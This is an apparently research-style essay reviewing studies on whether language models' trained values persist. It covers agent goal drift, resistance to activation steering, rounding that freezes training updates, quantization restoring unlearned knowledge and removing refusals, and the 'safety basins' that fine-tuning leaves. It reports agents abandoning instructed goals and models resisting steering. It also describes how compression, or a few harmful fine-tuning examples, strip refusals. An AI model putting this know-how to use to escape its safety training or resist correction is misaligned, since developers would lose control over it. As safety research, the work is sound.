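*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested how coding agents behave when two values conflict. Each agent received an instruction that favoured one value over the other and completed 12 tasks. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the opposite value. When the instruction favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke the instruction more and more often, until it did so in every run by the ninth task. It drifted little when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also gave up an instruction that went against privacy much more readily than one that protected it, whereas Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

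This asymmetry could mean that trained values have deeper basins than instructed ones. But an agent without any basins would behave the same way if it weighed its training, its instructions and the comments against one another. The runs without comments favour this simpler explanation. In those runs, GPT-5 mini followed the instruction against privacy throughout, whereas a basin around privacy should have pulled it back even without pressure from comments.

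*Inherited Goal Drift* provides better evidence of separate states. In one experiment, agents in the stock-trading simulation pursued profit for 15 steps, and the experimenters then changed the standing instructions to make minimising emissions the goal. The agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued to pursue profit.

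In those two models, the agent's history determined which of two distinct goals it followed, as with a switch. However, the old goal persisted through the record of the agent's earlier actions, and a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting usually adopted the new goal. A goal can therefore be discrete in an agent's behaviour without being a discrete state in its weights.

Text also helped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, the two models that kept to the profit goal after taking over from an agent that had strayed from it. Their instructions still contained the original goal, giving them a reference copy that the drift hadn't changed. A value stored only in a model's weights has no separate written copy.

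Apparent stability can also mean that a model never took on the value. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave models about 1,200 personas based on answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The personas discussed topics such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers, and kept summaries of these discussions. Only 2 to 7 percent of the personas drifted over repeated conversations, but more than half failed to express their assigned values from the start. Many personas with moderate values moved toward the same traditional outlook. An attractor could cause this, but so could a general bias in how models portray people.

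### Pushing a model and letting go

To test whether honesty is an attractor, for example, researchers would measure how far the model's activations lie along the honesty direction and how often the model tells the truth. They would push the activations toward dishonesty for a few sentences, remove the push, and keep measuring. If the model returned to its original level of honesty after small pushes but settled into a different stable state after large ones, the largest push from which it recovered would give the width of the basin. They would then repeat the test without removing the push.

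The text written during the push would complicate the test, because it stays in the conversation and can keep influencing the model. Researchers could control for this by giving the same text to a copy they had never pushed. No published experiment appears to have done all of this for a value, but several have done parts of it.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and followed them through later layers. Activations shifted in the middle layers tended to return toward their usual path, while those shifted at the very beginning or near the end often finished far from it. The experiment used a single prompt and didn't examine the model's values.

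*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) comes closer. It reports that activations occupy many separate basins, which together fill the space, and proposes that later layers correct small disturbances by returning activations to them. Steering would then work by moving activations from one basin to another, which the paper examines for refusals and for the language of a model's answers. Refusing a harmful request is at least close to holding a value. But these corrections happen between layers, and the model runs through its layers again for every token, so holding a value through a conversation would also require something that carries the state from one token to the next.

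The text itself can do this, and it can also preserve errors. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) studied answers that could turn out either true or false. Disturbing the activations at a single step turned true answers false in 87.5 percent of cases, while false answers were much harder to correct. If honesty worked the same way, the model would have an attractor for dishonesty rather than honesty.

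The clearest comparison between steering that stops and steering that continues tests whether models stay on topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models practical questions while steering them toward unrelated subjects. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation while the steering was still active. It explicitly corrected itself and gave a better answer in 3.8 percent of its responses, compared with less than 1 percent for the four smaller models.

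McKenzie and colleagues also gave the model the beginning of an off-topic answer without steering it, so that the disturbance happened once rather than continuing. The model tried to correct itself 7 to 13.5 percent of the time, and about 95 percent of those attempts worked. While it was being steered, it tried only 2 to 3 percent of the time, and about half of the attempts worked. The model therefore openly corrected itself and succeeded in roughly 7 to 13 percent of answers without steering, compared with 1 to 1.5 percent with it. These figures exclude any recoveries in which the model returned to the topic without saying so.

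The model's success rate under steering rose from 3.8 to 14.8 percent when it was told to stop and return to the question whenever it noticed itself going off-topic. McKenzie and colleagues warn that such resistance could also interfere with steering meant to make a model safer, because the model can't distinguish helpful from harmful steering.

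## Rounded weights and small training steps

A model's weights are literally discrete, though researchers have yet to find clear evidence that its activations hold values as separate states. A computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits, so it rounds any number that falls between two it can store. If a training step moves a weight slightly and rounding moves it back, rounding acts as a restoring force on that weight. In some training programs, this keeps most of the weights exactly where they started, yet the model's behaviour still changes.

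### How a computer rounds a weight

Bfloat16, a widely used number format, stores each weight in 16 bits. One bit records the sign and eight record the scale, like the exponent in scientific notation. The remaining seven divide the range between one power of two and the next into 128 equal parts, so the gaps between values grow with the size of the weight. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart.

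One of these values is 0.020020. Its nearest neighbors are 0.019897 and 0.020142, so the computer stores every number between about 0.019958 and 0.020081 as 0.020020. That range is the rounding cell of 0.020020. Suppose a weight starts at this value and training adds 0.000001 at each step. If the program keeps only the rounded weight, it calculates 0.020021, rounds this back to 0.020020, and starts the next step from there. After a million such steps, the weight is still 0.020020.

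Like frequent repair of the codewords one unit apart, rounding withstands a steady push indefinitely, as long as each step is smaller than half a cell. A step of 0.00007 would cross the edge, and rounding would then move the weight the rest of the way to 0.020142. Smaller weights have narrower cells, so steps of 0.000001 do change weights below about 0.0005.

Many training programs avoid losing small steps by keeping a second copy of every weight in a 32-bit format, whose values near 0.02 are only about two billionths apart. The program adds each step to this high-precision copy and then rounds the result for the model's calculations. If every step goes in the same direction, the first 61 leave the rounded weight unchanged, and the 62nd moves it to the next value. If each step went up or down at random, the rounded weight would take about 3,800 steps on average to change. Rounding therefore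 delays the effect of steady steps, and delays the effect of random ones much longer, but nothing moves the high-precision copy back. That copy also changes at every step, so it can't serve as a fixed reference.

Stochastic rounding removes the delay on average. The computer rounds each number randomly to one of the two neighbouring values, with probability proportional to how close each one is, instead of always choosing the nearer one. A number 0.000001 above 0.020020 rounds up about once in 122 attempts. Even if the program keeps only the rounded weight, a thousand such steps produce about eight upward moves, which add up to the intended change of 0.001. The method also adds noise, since the total for any one weight is typically off by about three moves.

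### Why reinforcement learning seems to change few weights

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and the training program makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after such training and found that only about 5 to 30 percent of their weights had changed. One of the methods it covered, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and left 95 percent of the weights unchanged in a model with 70 billion. By contrast, fine-tuning on written examples changed 85 to 94 percent of a model's weights.

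The changed weights were spread fairly evenly across the layers. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training and let only those weights change, they got almost the same model. They thought so few weights changed mainly because of the training text, since a model needs little adjustment to learn from answers close to those it would already give. If reinforcement learning does leave most of the network unchanged, older dispositions might survive there, which would be encouraging for goal stability. But they compared weights in bfloat16 and counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so the comparison missed many small changes.

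Numerical precision explains much of the pattern. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that each training step computed changes to about 99 percent of the weights, but about 99 percent of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. The high-precision copy accumulated the changes that were lost in rounding. They also cite an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which training entirely in 32-bit precision eliminated the effect. Reinforcement learning is especially prone to the effect because it needs a low learning rate, the setting that determines roughly how far each weight moves per step. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable.

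A comparison of two 16-bit formats supports this explanation. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, trained the same model in bfloat16 and in FP16, whose cells are one eighth as wide. After four steps, 1.2 percent of the weights had changed in bfloat16 and 9.2 percent in FP16. The share of changed weights therefore depends on the number format as well as on how far training has moved the model.

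The model also learned more slowly in bfloat16. Doubling the learning rate fixed this, but the model's word probabilities then moved about 1.5 times as far from the starting model's as they did in FP16 training at the same level of reward. The larger steps moved weights out of their rounding cells, but they also changed the model's behaviour more elsewhere. Stochastic rounding restored the speed without this extra change.

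### Different behaviour within the same rounding cells

The rounded model lags behind while the high-precision copy accumulates changes. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) measured a delay of 50 to 150 training steps in a model with 1.7 billion weights. They compare rounding to a filter that suppresses small, rapid changes and lets only sustained drift through. The programming assistant whose users kept objecting to its refusals was under sustained pressure, so such a filter would only postpone its drift. During the delay, anyone testing the rounded model would see little change.

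The delay can preserve a useful habit. On one set of puzzles, a model trained with stochastic rounding soon stopped writing out its reasoning and levelled off at 52 percent correct. With ordinary rounding, it kept writing out its reasoning and reached 67 percent. Gao and Gao reached about 71 percent by combining stochastic rounding with a running average of recent weights. The averaging is a deliberate delay whose length developers can choose, and it worked at least as well as the accidental delay from ordinary rounding.

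Their most revealing experiment used 64 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. After a single training step at a learning rate of 0.000001, the version of the model with 32-bit weights went from solving 17 percent of the puzzles to solving 84 percent. The version with rounded weights was still at 19 percent after three steps. The single step greatly changed the model's behaviour even though it moved each 32-bit weight by only about a millionth, leaving nearly all of them in their original rounding cells.

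Gao and Gao found an even clearer case on a programming test. At one point in training, the rounded model solved about 60 percent of the problems and the high-precision copy only 9 percent. The rounded model was made by rounding that copy, so each weight in the copy lay within the rounding cell of its counterpart. The combined rounding cells are therefore not a basin for the model's behaviour. Each cell limits only one weight, and tiny shifts in many weights can add up to a large effect.

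This also makes test results depend on the number format. A developer might test a model in bfloat16 and later release the high-precision copy in FP16, which preserves more of the accumulated changes. When Gao and Gao exported a copy in both formats, the bfloat16 version solved 58.5 percent of the programming problems and the FP16 version solved 16.5 percent. Gao and Gao measured only abilities, but a model's learned values could differ between formats in the same way.

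### Knowledge that comes back after rounding

Developers often quantize a finished model, rounding its weights much more coarsely, to eight or four bits each, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantized models that had been through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as the text of the Harry Potter novels. When the unlearning method also tried to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21 percent of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83 percent after four-bit quantization. Eight-bit quantization made little difference.

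The unlearned knowledge returned without further training, as it would if something were pulling the model back to its earlier state. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of weights that round to the same value. Unlearning uses low learning rates to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so the weights barely change. If the largest weight in a group is 200, four-bit rounding allows values 25 apart, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. The original model and the unlearned one then round to almost the same weights. With eight bits, the values are only about 1.6 apart, so more of the changes survive rounding.

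But small changes normally survive even coarse rounding if they are spread over many weights. Suppose a million weights lie at random positions in cells one unit wide, and training moves each of them up by 0.01. About 10,000 of them cross into the next cell, and rounding moves each of these by a whole unit. The total movement is then about 10,000 units, the same as it would be without rounding. The earlier bfloat16 example worked differently because the weight started at a value the format could store exactly, well away from the edges of its cell.

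Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, traced the disappearance of unlearning to the training programs. They examined seven public collections of unlearning code and found that two widely used programs kept only bfloat16 weights by default, without a high-precision copy, which froze between 83 and 95 percent of the trained weights. One of these programs omits the copy only when it runs on a single processor, so a developer using several might never see the problem. Two other programs, which trained only a few layers, left about 1 and 22 percent of those layers' weights unchanged.

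Where most weights stopped changing, nearly all of those that still changed were small. At a learning rate of 0.00001, about 99 percent of the changed weights were below 0.004 in size. Four-bit formats often have a wide cell around zero, so rounding can erase all of these changes at once. For example, if the largest weight in a group is 0.07, a format with 15 evenly spaced values rounds everything between about −0.0047 and 0.0047 to zero. The changed weights are no longer at random positions across many cells, so the changes no longer survive on average.

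Yuan and Yuan tested this by changing only whether the program used ordinary or stochastic rounding on the weights after each training step. After a model with seven billion weights was trained to unlearn a set of news articles, it scored zero for reproducing their text with either method. Rounding the trained weights to four bits raised the score to 30.2 for the model trained with ordinary rounding, but only to 0.09 for the one trained with stochastic rounding. Because this training had pushed the forgetting unusually far, they also tried stopping it earlier, while both models could still reproduce some text. Rounding to four bits then raised the score by 24.9 points for the model trained with ordinary rounding and 2.1 points for the one trained with stochastic rounding.

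They also trained a smaller model entirely in 32-bit precision and restricted which weights could change. Four-bit rounding brought back 26 points of the forgotten material when only the smallest weights could change, but none when the same number of randomly chosen weights could change. A similar restriction on the seven-billion-weight model reproduced only part of the recovery, so the size of the changes probably matters as well as their location.

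The two papers disagree about more sophisticated methods of rounding to four bits. Zhang and colleagues found that forgotten knowledge returned with these methods too, but Yuan and Yuan saw a large recovery of text only with coarse settings. The earlier paper didn't report how many weights shared a scale. That number strongly affects the width of the cells and may explain the difference.

### What happens to refusals

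A model's safety training can disappear in the same way. Yuan and Yuan trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to refuse harmful requests, using 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary ones. Ordinary rounding froze about 92 percent of the weights, but the model still learned to refuse. They then compressed the model in several ways and counted how many of 100 new harmful requests it refused. NF4, MXFP4 and FP4 are four-bit formats with differently spaced values.

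| Compression after training | Refusals if training used ordinary rounding | Refusals if training used stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| NF4 | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| MXFP4 | 85.7% | 99.0% |
| FP4 | 48.3% | 99.7% |
| Smallest 20 percent of weights set to zero | 12.3% | 99.3% |

Before compression, both versions of the model also refused more than 90 percent of a separate set of harmless requests, so neither had learned good judgement about harm. Yuan and Yuan therefore describe the experiment as a test of whether a refusal template survives, not of whether a model remains safe. The experiment still shows that compression can remove about half of a trained disposition's effect on behaviour, or almost none of it, depending on how the training program rounded the model's weights.

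Here, coarse rounding acts like the light switch's spring, but it pulls the model back to its state before the latest small steps. Training with ordinary rounding raised the model's probability of giving the trained refusal from about 6 percent to 91 percent, and FP4 compression lowered it to 12 percent. Developers usually train in the intended values late, so a process that erases recent small changes could remove those values and leave older dispositions in place.

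### Rounding can block a correction

Rounding can erase small training steps whatever their purpose, so if a model had learned to deceive its users, rounding could erase a careful correction just as it erases harmful drift. Unlearning is an attempt at correction, and Yuan and Yuan found cases where freezing weakened it even before compression. In one, a model gave the answers it was supposed to forget with a probability of 92 percent. Unlearning lowered this to 6 percent with stochastic rounding but only to 50 percent with ordinary rounding. Ordinary rounding also did more damage to the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. The probability of those answers fell from 91 to 52 percent with ordinary rounding, but only to 89 percent with stochastic rounding.

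Stochastic rounding can also let training change the model too much. With a different unlearning method, it removed the unwanted answers completely but reduced the probability of the answers worth keeping to 26 percent. Yuan and Yuan therefore advise developers to adjust the learning rate or the length of training when they change the rounding method.

Developers can also make a correction survive rounding by taking larger training steps. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted knowledge. In one test on the Harry Potter novels, after four-bit rounding, this reduced the score for reproducing the text from 66 to zero, though the score for knowledge worth keeping also fell, from 53 to 43. When Yuan and Yuan tried the method on a smaller model, it failed at a low learning rate and worked at a higher one. Updating the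 whole model at the higher rate worked better still, which suggests the larger steps mattered more than the choice of parts.

Others concentrate the changes in fewer places. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) freeze the original weights, train small additional matrices at learning rates at least ten times higher than usual for unlearning, and merge them into the model before rounding it. In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) update only the layers that most affect the unwanted knowledge and least affect the rest of the model. But harmful training with equally large or concentrated steps would survive rounding just as well.

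## Random changes to weights compared with changes made by training

Rounding moves each weight by at most half the gap between adjacent rounded values. Researchers have also tested much larger changes by adding random noise to every weight of a trained model. Models often still refuse harmful requests after a surprising amount of noise, but a far smaller change made by training can remove these refusals.

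### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested four chat models with seven or eight billion weights each: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They picked a random direction (a random number for every weight) and scaled it so that each layer's part was as large as that layer's weights. They then added multiples of this direction, between −0.5 and 0.5, to the model's weights and gave each altered copy 80 harmful requests.

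Copies whose weights were close to the original's refused as reliably as the original did. Beyond a certain distance, refusals collapsed abruptly. Peng and colleagues called the region where refusals survive the "safety basin" and found one in all four models. It was wider in the Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights than in the one with seven billion. Llama 2's scores on multiple-choice exams in algebra, history and foreign policy, by contrast, changed gradually with distance.

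The test counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, including gibberish. Gibberish explains only the part of the collapse at larger changes, because Llama 2 stayed fluent up to a fraction of about 0.4 and had stopped refusing before then. Changes of the same size in opposite directions along one random line also damaged different things. At −0.25, the model correctly worked out that a startup had spent $12,000 over two years, but it also began a guide to creating computer viruses. At +0.25, it refused to write the guide but said the question about the startup lacked information.

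The width of the basin also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers usually place at the start of every conversation. Peng and colleagues scored each model by roughly the average percentage of harmful requests that its altered copies refused. Removing the system prompt lowered the score of an early version of Mistral from 74 to 21, although its weights were the same. A developer who changes the prompt may therefore move the edge of the safety basin without any training.

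### Basins inside basins

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, found similar regions, or basins, for capabilities as well as for safety. Altered models perform almost identically within a basin and lose the capability altogether outside it. Pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, creates a basin for basic capabilities. Fine-tuning then creates basins within it for specific capabilities, such as maths, coding and safety.

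This fits the copy of Llama 2 that could still do arithmetic and write fluently but no longer refused to help with viruses. The noise had moved its weights out of the safety basin but not out of the larger one. A model could therefore lose a trained value without showing any loss of general competence.

The two studies differ on what happens to abilities. Peng and colleagues saw exam scores change gradually, while Chen and colleagues describe a flat region. The exam result is the weaker evidence because it comes from three subjects in one model along one random direction. In both studies, larger models tolerate more noise, and Chen and colleagues found that the flat region grows with model size. This is encouraging if the disturbance a goal has to survive is random.

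### Are the steep walls in the model or in the scoring?

Chen and colleagues found a flat floor with steep walls, the shape a discrete representation would produce, when they scored the model pass-or-fail. When they used likelihoods instead, which are the probabilities the model assigns to particular answers, the scores changed smoothly.

A smooth decline can easily produce a cliff. Suppose noise gradually lowers the probability that a model begins its answer with a refusal. If the model always gives the more probable answer, as in Peng and colleagues' tests, the results look like this:

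| Probability of refusing | Result if the model always gives the likelier answer | Refusals if it picks answers by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | refuses | 99 in 100 |
| 80% | refuses | 80 in 100 |
| 51% | refuses | 51 in 100 |
| 49% | complies | 49 in 100 |

The pass-or-fail test shows no change as the probability falls from 99 to 51 percent, and then shows a total loss. Many chatbots pick their words partly at random, in proportion to each word's probability, so their users would encounter the decline long before it appeared in the test.

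Chen and colleagues define their basins by performance, with good reason. People who use a model see its answers, not the probabilities behind them. If the model gives the same answers whether their probability is 99 or 80 percent, the difference doesn't matter for many purposes.

Scoring also can't fully explain why refusals fell so steeply. If each of the 80 harmful requests had stopped being refused at a different distance, the share refused would have fallen gradually, much as the exam scores did, even though exam answers are also marked right or wrong. The steep drop means that many requests flipped at about the same distance. They may all depend on some shared mechanism, which would be a property of the model rather than of the scoring.

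However, this discreteness doesn't protect a value the way a repetition code protects a stored bit. The code fully restores a damaged bit, so errors don't build up from one repair to the next. Here the rounding happens when the model chooses its words, and that choice has no effect on the weights. A model with a 51 percent probability of refusing gives the same answer as one with a 99 percent probability, but the next small disturbance can make the first model comply. Training acts on the probabilities, so it can keep pushing a value toward the point where the answer changes while the pass-or-fail score stays perfect.

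*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the idea of a safety basin and concludes that fine-tuning can destroy safety suddenly, whereas abilities usually fade gradually and can be recovered. Developers who update a model repeatedly might get earlier warning of a loss of safety if they measured the model's probability of refusing as well as whether it refuses.

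### Directions that lead out of the basin

Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmful examples. Ten examples raised its compliance with 520 harmful requests from 0.2 percent to 85 percent, and a hundred raised it to 95 percent. Copies saved during the longer training showed the model moving further from its original weights with each pass through the data, until it left the basin. They had to plot this path along the line from the original model to the final one. A random direction would not have shown it, because in a space with billions of dimensions almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the path that training takes.

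Mixing a hundred safe examples with the hundred harmful ones kept the model inside the basin and its compliance near the original level. The harmful examples were the same in both cases, so whether the model left the basin depended on the rest of the data.

Chen and colleagues compared random directions with the directions of fine-tuning and with the worst-case direction, calculated to do the most damage for a given distance. The model keeps its abilities over a wide range of changes in random directions but loses them after a very small change in the worst-case direction. Fine-tuning can fall anywhere between these extremes. They argue that harmless fine-tuning preserves earlier abilities as long as the weights stay within the range, or basin, found with random noise, but that fine-tuning intended to cause harm runs close to the worst-case direction, so a wide basin gives little protection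 against it.

How far the weights move is a poor guide to how a model's behavior changes. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows this with a model of 14 billion weights and a set of knowledge that its developers might want to remove. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. An unlearning method aimed at this knowledge moved the weights a distance of about 443. Random noise moved them a similar distance, about 404, but lowered accuracy on the targeted questions only from 58 to 56 percent. The noisy model had forgotten almost nothing, which made it seem at first to resist attempts to restore the knowledge.

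Fine-tuning can move a model's weights in steep directions even when no attacker is involved. *LoX* (2025) measured how often Llama 2 complied with harmful requests as its weights moved in the direction taken by ordinary fine-tuning, on general instructions in one test and school maths problems in another. The safety-trained model was in a narrow valley where compliance was low, and harmless fine-tuning could move it out of that valley. One theory, based on the curvature of the loss, is that such training can turn toward steep directions even if it starts in a safe one.

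Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, defined an "alignment direction" by subtracting the weights of a model without safety training from those of the same model with it. Llama 2 stayed safe when they moved its weights a long way along this direction, but became unsafe after a short move in the direction taken by harmful fine-tuning. They call this a "narrow safety basin".

Their explanation is less convincing than the measurement. They found that the harmful direction is almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and they use the set of all directions perpendicular to the alignment direction as an approximation of the dangerous ones. But their random directions were also within half a degree of perpendicular, and random changes leave refusals intact. So only some perpendicular directions can be harmful, and the angle alone can't identify them.

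Random changes can also push a model in a consistent direction if a developer selects among them. One way to improve a model is to make many copies, add different noise to each, and keep the copy that does best on some task. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) reports that this works well even for large language models, with diffuse side effects on unrelated tasks. If a company kept the copies that closed the most sales, and honesty reduced sales, the selected changes would tend to share a direction that weakened honesty.

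### What a noise test can guarantee

Chen and colleagues proved that tolerance of random noise does give some protection against every possible direction, including the worst. The proof concerns a smoothed score, which is the model's average score, between 0 and 1, over many copies with random noise added to their weights. Let p be the smoothed score and σ the typical size of the noise on each weight. If training then moves the weights by a total length L, in any direction, the new smoothed score is at least

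Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 90 percent of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.003 and the smoothed score is 0.9. If training moves the weights by a length of 0.003, then L/σ is 1. Subtracting 1 from 1.28 leaves 0.28, and 61 percent of the curve lies below 0.28, so the guaranteed score is 0.61. The guarantee weakens quickly with distance:

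| Length of the change | Guaranteed smoothed score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.0038 | 0.50 |
| 0.006 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

These lengths are much smaller than the length of the noise. In a model with 7.6 billion weights, noise of 0.003 per weight has a total length of 0.003 × √7,600,000,000, or about 260. The model can score 0.9 on average after random changes of that length, but the theorem guarantees a score of only 0.5 after a chosen change of length 0.0038, about 68,000 times shorter.

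The gap arises because random noise spreads over 7.6 billion independent directions. Noise with a total length of 260 typically moves the weights by only about 0.003 along any single direction fixed in advance, so a noise test covers the direction that matters only to about that distance.

Suppose a model's refusals depend on one combination of weights, and disappear completely once the weights move more than 0.0038 along that direction. Random noise pushes about 10 percent of copies past this threshold, so the smoothed score is 0.9. Training that moved the weights directly toward the threshold would need to move them only 0.0038 to reach it. The noise test gives the same result for this fragile model as for a robust one that fails 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, so no theorem based on that result alone could guarantee a safe distance greater than 0.0038.

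The theorem gives only a minimum, so real models may be much sturdier than the imaginary one. But that minimum is too low to cover ordinary training. A single step that changed each of 7.6 billion weights by one millionth would have a length of about 0.087, more than 20 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to 0.5. The theorem also applies to the average over noisy copies, not to the single model that developers release. Researchers have to measure the directions that training takes to learn how far a model can safely move in them.

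### Widening the basin

Training can make the flat region larger. In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues pre-trained a language model with random noise added to its weights. This favours weights that still work well when changed slightly, because the model has to predict text with the noise present throughout training. The resulting model had a wider basin and forgot less when they later fine-tuned it.

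That is useful evidence that tolerance to random noise carries over, at least partly, to changes made by training. But it concerns ordinary forgetting in a small model, not training aimed against what the model had learned. The size of weight change that the guarantee covers also grows only in proportion to the noise the model can tolerate. If a model kept its smoothed score of 0.9 with five times as much noise, the guaranteed score would fall to 0.5 for a weight change of length about 0.019, well short of the single step of 0.087.

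*LoX* widens the safe distance after training is complete by moving the weights further in the direction that safety training moved them, away from the edge of the narrow valley and into a flatter zone. Harmless fine-tuning then has to move the weights further before refusals fail, but if LoX itself moves them too far, the model breaks.

Two models with almost equal scores on an ordinary safety test can differ greatly in how much their weights can change before they become unsafe. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on ordinary instructions and compared ways of preserving or repairing its safety. They then added random noise to the weights and calculated the same average score as Peng and colleagues.

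| Method | Harmful answers without noise | Average safety score with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.7% | 21.1 |
| SaLoRA, an existing protective method | 3.4% | 32.1 |
| Bach and colleagues' repair method | 1.5% | 56.1 |

The last two models differ by about two percentage points without noise, but by 24 points with it. A developer who tested them only without noise might consider them almost equally safe to update again.

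It is less certain whether the noise score predicts damage from fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues proposed that it does, and Llama 2, which scored higher than Vicuna, remained slightly safer after the same harmful training. But that comparison covered only two models, and after ten harmful examples they complied with 85 and 89 percent of harmful requests. The difference in their noise scores therefore corresponded to little practical difference in safety after harmful fine-tuning.

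### A flat region has no spring

In all these noise experiments, researchers alter the weights of a copy of the model, test it and discard it. This measures how much change a behaviour tolerates. It can't show a restoring force that would return the weights to their earlier values, because the weights stay fixed between the alteration and the test.

If the bottom of a loss basin were completely flat, training would not undo random changes to the weights within it, because training moves weights down the slope of the loss. The weights would stay wherever the last change left them.

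Random changes therefore still accumulate. Suppose each update moves each of 7.6 billion weights up or down at random by a millionth. The changes partly cancel, but after about nine million updates they reach 0.003 per weight, the noise level in the earlier example. If each weight instead moves in the same direction at every update, the model covers that distance in 3,000 updates, and it may reach an edge much sooner if the direction is harmful.

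The trained model is also not always at the best point in the region. In Peng and colleagues' exam tests, Llama 2 did best in algebra with its weights moved 0.2 along the random direction, and it did slightly better in foreign policy at 0.15 than at its trained weights. An earlier version of Vicuna, tested without its system prompt, was more vulnerable at its trained weights than at nearby random ones. Training had not brought these models to the middle of a basin for the behaviour being tested.

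A weaker kind of recovery may be possible because the likelihoods are smooth. Even where the pass-or-fail result is constant, the probability of refusal may still change with the weights, so if it had slipped from 99 percent to 51 percent, renewed safety training could raise it again. The restoring force would then come from that training. The hundred safe examples mixed in with the harmful ones probably worked this way, because each pass through the data included some updates that favoured refusal.

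Yang and colleagues supply a similar force without any safety examples. They add a penalty to the loss, and this penalty grows as the weights move away from the original model at right angles to the alignment direction, so each update also pulls the weights partly back. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The penalty reduced harmful answers from 17.6 to 4.0 percent with no loss of accuracy on the intended task. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, it reduced harmful answers from 46.8 to 6.0 percent. The pull lasts only while the penalty is in the training program, so if a developer later fine-tuned the same model without it, nothing in the weights would resist drift.

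## How further training weakens trained values

Ordinary fine-tuning includes no such penalty. Its loss measures only how well the model does on the new examples, so training will change a weight if that helps with those examples, even when other abilities depend on it. Neural networks therefore tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The five-unit network showed this on a small scale when, after learning a revised pattern twice, it turned the original pattern into the revised one.

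Chan explains in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that forgetting is a smaller problem in large models because they have more capacity and their skills interfere less. Developers can reduce it further by replaying old training data or using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Trained values may be more fragile than skills. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b to act as an assistant, but Chan mentions that Jack Morris turned it back into something like a plain text predictor by training it on a small collection of web pages.

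### Why a harmless path can bend

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to explain why training on harmless data such as maths problems can weaken a model's refusals. Earlier research had found that changing a particular 3 percent of a model's weights destroys its safety, while changing a random 3 percent has almost no effect. If safety depends on so few of a model's billions of weights, training on an unrelated task should rarely affect it.

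Their theory starts from a model that behaves exactly as its developers want, so its weights are at the bottom of a valley in the loss. Moving the weights a short distance y in some direction raises the loss by about ½λy², where λ is the curvature in that direction. They calculate the curvature from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes affect the model's answer probabilities. The curvature is high in a few sensitive directions and close to zero in the rest. A random step, like the noise in the earlier tests, would barely move the weights in the sensitive directions.

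Training steps aren't random, though, and their direction changes as the weights move. For example, suppose a model has two weights, x, which helps with the new task, and y, which refusals depend on. Both start at zero, and the loss on the new task is −x − 0.02xy. At first the slope is entirely along x, so training doesn't change y. Once x has grown, raising y also lowers the loss. After training for time t, x is about t and y is about 0.01t². If the curvature along y is 2, the harm to refusals is y².

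| Training time | Movement along x | Movement along y | Harm to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

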